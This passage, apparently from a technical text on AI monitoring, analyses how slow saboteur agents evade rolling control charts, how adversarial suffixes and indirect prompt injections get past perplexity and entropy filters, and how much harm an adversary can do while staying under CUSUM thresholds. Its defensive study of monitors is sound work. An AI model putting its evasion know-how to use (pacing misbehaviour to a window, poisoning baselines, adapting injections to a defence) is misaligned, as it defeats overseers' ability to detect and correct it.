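Helm and colleagues then had one agent sabotage the group. From step 400, it answered other agents with a planted phrase at a rate that rose to 75%. The rolling chart signalled clearly when the rate rose over 10 steps. But when the rise took 800 steps, the chart's limits moved with the group and it rarely signalled, even though the honest agents' accuracy fell and stayed down.

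They repeated the simulation 100 times under each of three conditions: no saboteur, a rise over 100 steps, and a rise over 800 steps. To save money, they replaced the language model in these runs with a simple program that looks up stored answers. The fast rise caused a spike in alarms with limits at 2, 3 and 5 standard deviations. The slow rise caused fewer alarms, and at 5 standard deviations its alarm rate was almost the same as with no saboteur. Limits that wide catch little in any case, so this result is weaker evidence than the same result at 3 standard deviations would have been.

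In a larger simulation, 100 saboteurs among 100,000 agents spread the phrase to 57% of the honest ones without raising the alarm rate, but comparisons at this scale are often based on only a few alarms. With the original 50 questions, one saboteur could spread the phrase to every honest agent, and in groups of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

Some of this Helm and colleagues prove. If healthy values are independent draws from one distribution and the mean jumps, a rolling chart's alarm rate returns exactly to its false-alarm rate once the window has filled with new values. A CUSUM doesn't escape this if it takes its reference from the same window. They also prove that a slow enough saboteur can go undetected. To shift the monitored number by $\delta$, the saboteurs misbehave at each step with probability

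$$p_L = \frac{2\delta}{C_1 L w}$$

where $w$ is the window, $L$ the number of windows over which they spread the attack, and $C_1$ the effect of one bad answer. The expected number of bad answers is the same for every $L$, but the shift within any one window shrinks towards zero as $L$ grows.

The proof requires enough saboteurs and a $\delta$ below an upper limit. It also assumes that bad answers have the same total effect however thinly the saboteurs spread them. This assumption may not hold for agents that favour recent memories. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated data violate the assumption of independent draws.

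They combine these results into a trade-off theorem, which states that fixed baselines flag legitimate learning and rolling baselines miss slow adversaries. Their proof establishes only these two failures, not that fixed limits catch every adversary or that rolling limits tolerate every healthy change. In the worked example, steady drift multiplied the rolling chart's false alarms by eight. The proof also wrongly puts the chance of an alarm close to 1 for any healthy shift beyond the limits. At a shift of exactly three standard deviations, the chance is one half per time step. The conclusion still holds, because an alarm is nearly certain within a few time steps.

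The simulations can't settle the conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and catch every adversary. They also don't quite show how the charts would perform in use, because Helm and colleagues fitted the embedding to the whole series at once, so the value at step 500 depends partly on what the agents did at step 1,000. A live monitor would have to fix its coordinates on an early reference period, and an adversary active during that period could distort them.

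Outside information might ease the trade-off. Forty of the fifty questions have answers that never change, so an operator could grade those replies against a fixed key, and legitimate learning would not lower the grade. A saboteur could respond by corrupting only the replies to the other ten, which the operator would then have to check against current facts.

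## Testing monitors on adversarial inputs

The slow saboteurs got past a rolling chart because they acted slowly relative to its window. Few tests of monitors include an opponent of this kind. Most show whether a monitor notices inputs designed to make the monitored model misbehave. A monitor can do well on these tests and still do badly when the designer of the inputs has also taken the monitor into account.

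### Perplexity filters

By 2023, programs could search for a string of tokens that makes a chat model comply with a request it would normally refuse. The early strings, called adversarial suffixes because they follow the request, were mostly gibberish. That suggested monitoring perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

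$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two such filters on five small chat models. One used the perplexity of the whole prompt and the other the highest perplexity in any stretch of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest value among harmful requests without a suffix. At most 1% of the optimised prompts passed, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged an average of 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter 9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16% across models. The thresholds ruled out alarms only on the requests used to set them, and those requests were not exchangeable with ordinary instructions.

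Many harmless texts have high perplexity, and Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that code, web addresses and mathematics can all trigger a perplexity filter. Newer attacks are also harder to detect by perplexity. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), one of them raised the average perplexity of only 9 of 21 example prompts. Perplexity varied so much between prompts that any threshold would have caused many errors, and the paper recommends such filters only alongside other defences.

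### A CUSUM on token entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change within the prompt instead. As the model reads, their monitor records the entropy of the model's prediction for each next token. The baseline is the median entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator puts before every user message. The monitor then runs a CUSUM on the standardized deviations from that baseline.

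The test set for the CUSUM contained 1,012 adversarial prompts from five attack methods and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have a similar perplexity distribution. Whole-prompt perplexity therefore distinguished the two groups only about as well as chance, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. The table compares the CUSUM with the best windowed perplexity filter for each model.

| Model | F1, windowed perplexity | F1, entropy CUSUM | AUROC, windowed perplexity | AUROC, entropy CUSUM |
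|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned the limits for F1 on data that were half attacks, which again leads to frequent false alarms. Flagging every prompt in such data would give an F1 of 0.67. On LLaMA-2-7B, the F1 was 0.82 and 20% of the flagged prompts were harmless, which implies a detection rate of about 85% and a false-alarm rate of about 22% per prompt. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were adversarial, 0.4% of alarms would be real. They also report both rates for a separate, smaller test, in which the CUSUM detected 84% of attacks and raised false alarms on 29% of harmless prompts, compared with 82% and 37%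 for windowed perplexity.

The improvement comes from adding up evidence rather than from using entropy. A CUSUM on the log-probabilities used to compute perplexity reached an F1 of 0.87 on LLaMA-2-7B, compared with 0.82 for entropy.

Prompt length may also explain some of this result. Alshaalan and Rodrigues set the allowance $k$ to 0, so the sum tends to climb higher on longer prompts. Setting $k = -0.5$ adds half a unit at every token, which makes the score partly a measure of length, and F1 rose on all six models. Adding a suffix lengthens a request, and harmless prompts matched by perplexity can still differ in length, so token count would have been a useful baseline.

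When Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned the limit on some attack methods and tested it on another, the average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. That is slightly below the F1 of windowed perplexity, which it had previously exceeded. Much of the fall came from the test sets having far fewer attacks than harmless prompts. With 200 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, the rates implied for LLaMA-2-7B would give an F1 of about 0.57.

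The CUSUM monitor looks more useful as a first layer. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, a language model trained to recognise unsafe prompts detected 85% of attacks and flagged about 1.1% of harmless prompts. When it read only the prompts that the CUSUM forwarded, it was called 42% less often, detected 82% of attacks and flagged about 0.8% of harmless prompts. The reduction in calls is probably overestimated, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the CUSUM's threshold using results on the same stream.

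Some attacks in these tests were designed to keep perplexity low, and others to deceive the safety model. None targeted the entropy CUSUM, though Alshaalan and Rodrigues identify such attacks as a risk.

### Detection rates under selection

A detection rate is an average over the failures in a test set. If kind $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of them and the monitor detects a share $D_i$ of that kind, the overall rate is

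$$D = \sum_i w_i D_i$$

The evaluator chooses the weights $w_i$ in a test, but in deployment an adversary chooses them and can put all the weight on the kind of attack with the lowest detection rate $D_i$. Suppose a monitor always detects 19 kinds of attack and never detects a twentieth. Its detection rate is 95% on a test set with equal numbers of each kind, but zero against an adversary who has found the twentieth kind and uses only that.

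Selection can happen without an adversary. If the invoice company fixes every fault that the monitor detects, only the faults that the monitor misses remain, so the monitor's detection rate falls even though nobody has changed it.

Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters against an attack that also aimed for low perplexity. The whole-prompt filter missed nearly every adversarial prompt, while the windowed filter still caught about 80%. Lowering the perplexity also greatly weakened the attack, and these prompts were hardly more effective than requests with no suffix. In the most successful variation, 32% of prompts passed the windowed filter and 52% of attacks worked. Jain and colleagues concluded that the search methods of 2023 had difficulty producing prompts that were both fluent and effective, but the later methods in the entropy study do this much better.

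Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied indirect prompt injection, in which malicious instructions arrive in material the model retrieves, such as an e-mail. Against a perplexity filter with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, even though nobody had adapted it to the filter. The team then adapted three attack methods to each of eight defences. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as the original.

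Shi and colleagues' clearest example of this error concerns the model's own resistance to attacks, not a monitor's. Gemini 2.5 had been trained on attacks against earlier versions. On a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, the attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. New attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 54% of the time in one scenario and 95% in another. Shi and colleagues write that the fixed set alone would have led them to overestimate the model's robustness.

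In the other eight combinations, the adapted attack did worse than the original. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence had interfered with the search for an attack without making the system safer. An evaluator should therefore try both the original and adapted attacks and report whichever result is worse for the defender. Even if both fail, a successful attack may still exist.

### The largest harm that goes unnoticed

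Engineers who protect water works and power grids measure how much harm an adversary can do without being detected. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) assumes an adversary who knows the monitor's model, statistic and threshold, and who always stays below that threshold. The detection rate is then zero at every threshold, so plotting it against the false-alarm rate can't show which monitor is better. The paper instead plots the largest deviation per unit of time that the adversary can cause unnoticed against the mean time between false alarms. The better of two monitors allows less harm for the same frequency of false alarms.

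The CUSUM recursion shows why this harm is never zero. Resetting to zero can only raise the upward sum, so at every step

$$C_t \ge C_{t-1} + r_t - k$$

Adding up the inequality over $n$ steps from $C_0 = 0$ gives $C_n \ge \sum r_t - nk$. If there has been no alarm, $C_n$ is at most $h$, so

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \le h + nk$$

A constant residual of $k + h/n$ reaches this bound exactly. A test applied to each step separately, with limit $c$, allows a total residual of $nc$ over $n$ steps. The table applies both formulas to a 120-step episode, assuming independent, normally distributed healthy residuals and alarms in both directions. The CUSUM run lengths come from Siegmund's approximation.

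| Rule | Limit | Mean steps between false alarms | Steps to detect an ordinary shift of 1 | Largest unnoticed total in 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step test | 1.95 | 20 | 6 | 234 |
| Single-step test | 3.07 | 470 | 52 | 368 |
| CUSUM, $k = 0.5$ | 2 | 20 | 4 | 62 |
| CUSUM, $k = 0.5$ | 5 | 470 | 10 | 65 |
| CUSUM, $k = 0.1$ | 14.5 | 470 | 17 | 26.5 |

Lowering the limit of the single-step test cuts the unnoticed total by about a third but causes a false alarm every 20 steps. For the CUSUM with $k = 0.5$, a lower limit hardly helps, because 60 of the 65 units come from the allowance. A smaller allowance with a higher limit reduces the total much further without more false alarms, but ordinary failures then take longer to detect. The operator can't reduce the total to zero this way, because at $k = 0$ the limit has to be about 29 to keep false alarms equally rare, which raises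 the total again.

These totals apply to an adversary who can set every residual exactly, as someone who falsifies a sensor can. Urbina and colleagues point out that an adversary who manipulates a pump or valve can't fully predict the resulting measurement and has to leave a margin for error. An attacker who acts through a language model probably has to do the same, because the model's output is partly random.

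Urbina and colleagues first tested monitors on a room-sized water treatment plant. A CUSUM on the residuals of a simple linear model detected all the random attacks they tried on the water's acidity. But even with a more detailed linear model, their adaptive adversary could lower the pH below 5, enough to damage the plant's membranes, in under three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes.

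In another test the adversary tried to make a tank overflow. The single-step test prevented this only with very frequent false alarms, while a CUSUM with 170 minutes between false alarms prevented it throughout. The 170-minute figure is based on only about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation. The CUSUM also limited the harm better than the single-step test on recorded data from a large water utility and in simulations of a power grid, except at grid settings where false alarms came every few seconds.

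Some control engineers allow the adversary to cause alarms as long as the alarm rate barely changes, according to *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017). This is realistic when an operator already receives 500 false alarms a day and would hardly notice one more.

The measure is harder to apply to agents, because a residual in an agent's telemetry has no fixed relation to harm. A miscopied invoice amount, for example, leaves no residual. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own field, where an adversary who controls every sensor and actuator can drive the plant into any state while keeping the residuals at zero.

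The invoice company could still define harm as euros paid wrongly per 1,000 episodes. It could then have testers cause as much harm as they can at each threshold without triggering an alarm. The resulting curve would be a lower bound on the worst case, since the testers may miss the best attack. It would also apply only to a fixed baseline. If the baseline adapts, the undetected harm can keep growing as the limits move. An adversary who gets failures into the healthy data can also widen the limits from the start.

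### Signals, checks and audits

An adversary who has to keep several related quantities plausible can deviate less without being noticed than one who has to disguise only one. Suppose output length and latency have a correlation of 0.9, and the adversary can change only the length. At one false alarm in 370 steps, a limit on length alone allows a deviation of 3 standard deviations. A limit on the Mahalanobis distance of the pair, with the same false-alarm rate, allows only 1.5. Urbina and colleagues found this effect in the utility's data, where modeling two signals together allowed less unnoticed deviation than modeling one. However, they chose a pair with a correlation of 0.9996 and assumed that the adversary controlled only one of the two signals. Most of an agent's telemetry comes from the same few model outputs, so one input may be able to shift all of it.

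A monitor is harder to manipulate if it doesn't read text the adversary can write. Shi and colleagues tested a classifier that compares the user's request with the action the model is about to take and never reads the retrieved material. If the user asked for a summary and the model is about to send an e-mail, the classifier can detect the mismatch without reading the retrieved e-mail that caused it. This was the strongest defence they tested, and it kept a high detection rate against adapted attacks. It can miss a harmful action that resembles the request, such as forwarding messages to the wrong address when the user asked to forward some. It may also flag harmless actions that look unrelated to the request, but Shi and colleagues did not measure how often.

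Combining defences can help even when one of them is weak. In one scenario, 95% of the strongest attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 alone, but 6% succeeded when a warning about private data was placed after the untrusted text. With the same warning, 11% succeeded against the older Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection came from the warning and a little from the model's training.

Deterministic checks, such as Dubey's program that recomputes a total, tolerate no deviation in the quantity they check. An adversary gains nothing from knowing the rule, but can still falsify the documents the program computes the total from, or do harm somewhere the program doesn't check.

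Random audits don't depend on the score at all. If the company reviews a random share $q$ of its episodes and a reviewer always recognises a bad one, the chance of finding at least one of $m$ bad episodes is

$$1 - (1-q)^m$$

With $q$ at 1%, or 100 reviews a day, this is 63% for 100 bad episodes and 95% for 300. An adversary who causes ten bad episodes a day would go undetected for ten days on average, even if the monitor scores every episode as ordinary. None of the studies above tested such audits, and the calculation fails if the adversary can predict which episodes the company will review or can fool the reviewer. Audits also do little against an adversary who needs only one bad episode, since it would escape review 99% of the time.
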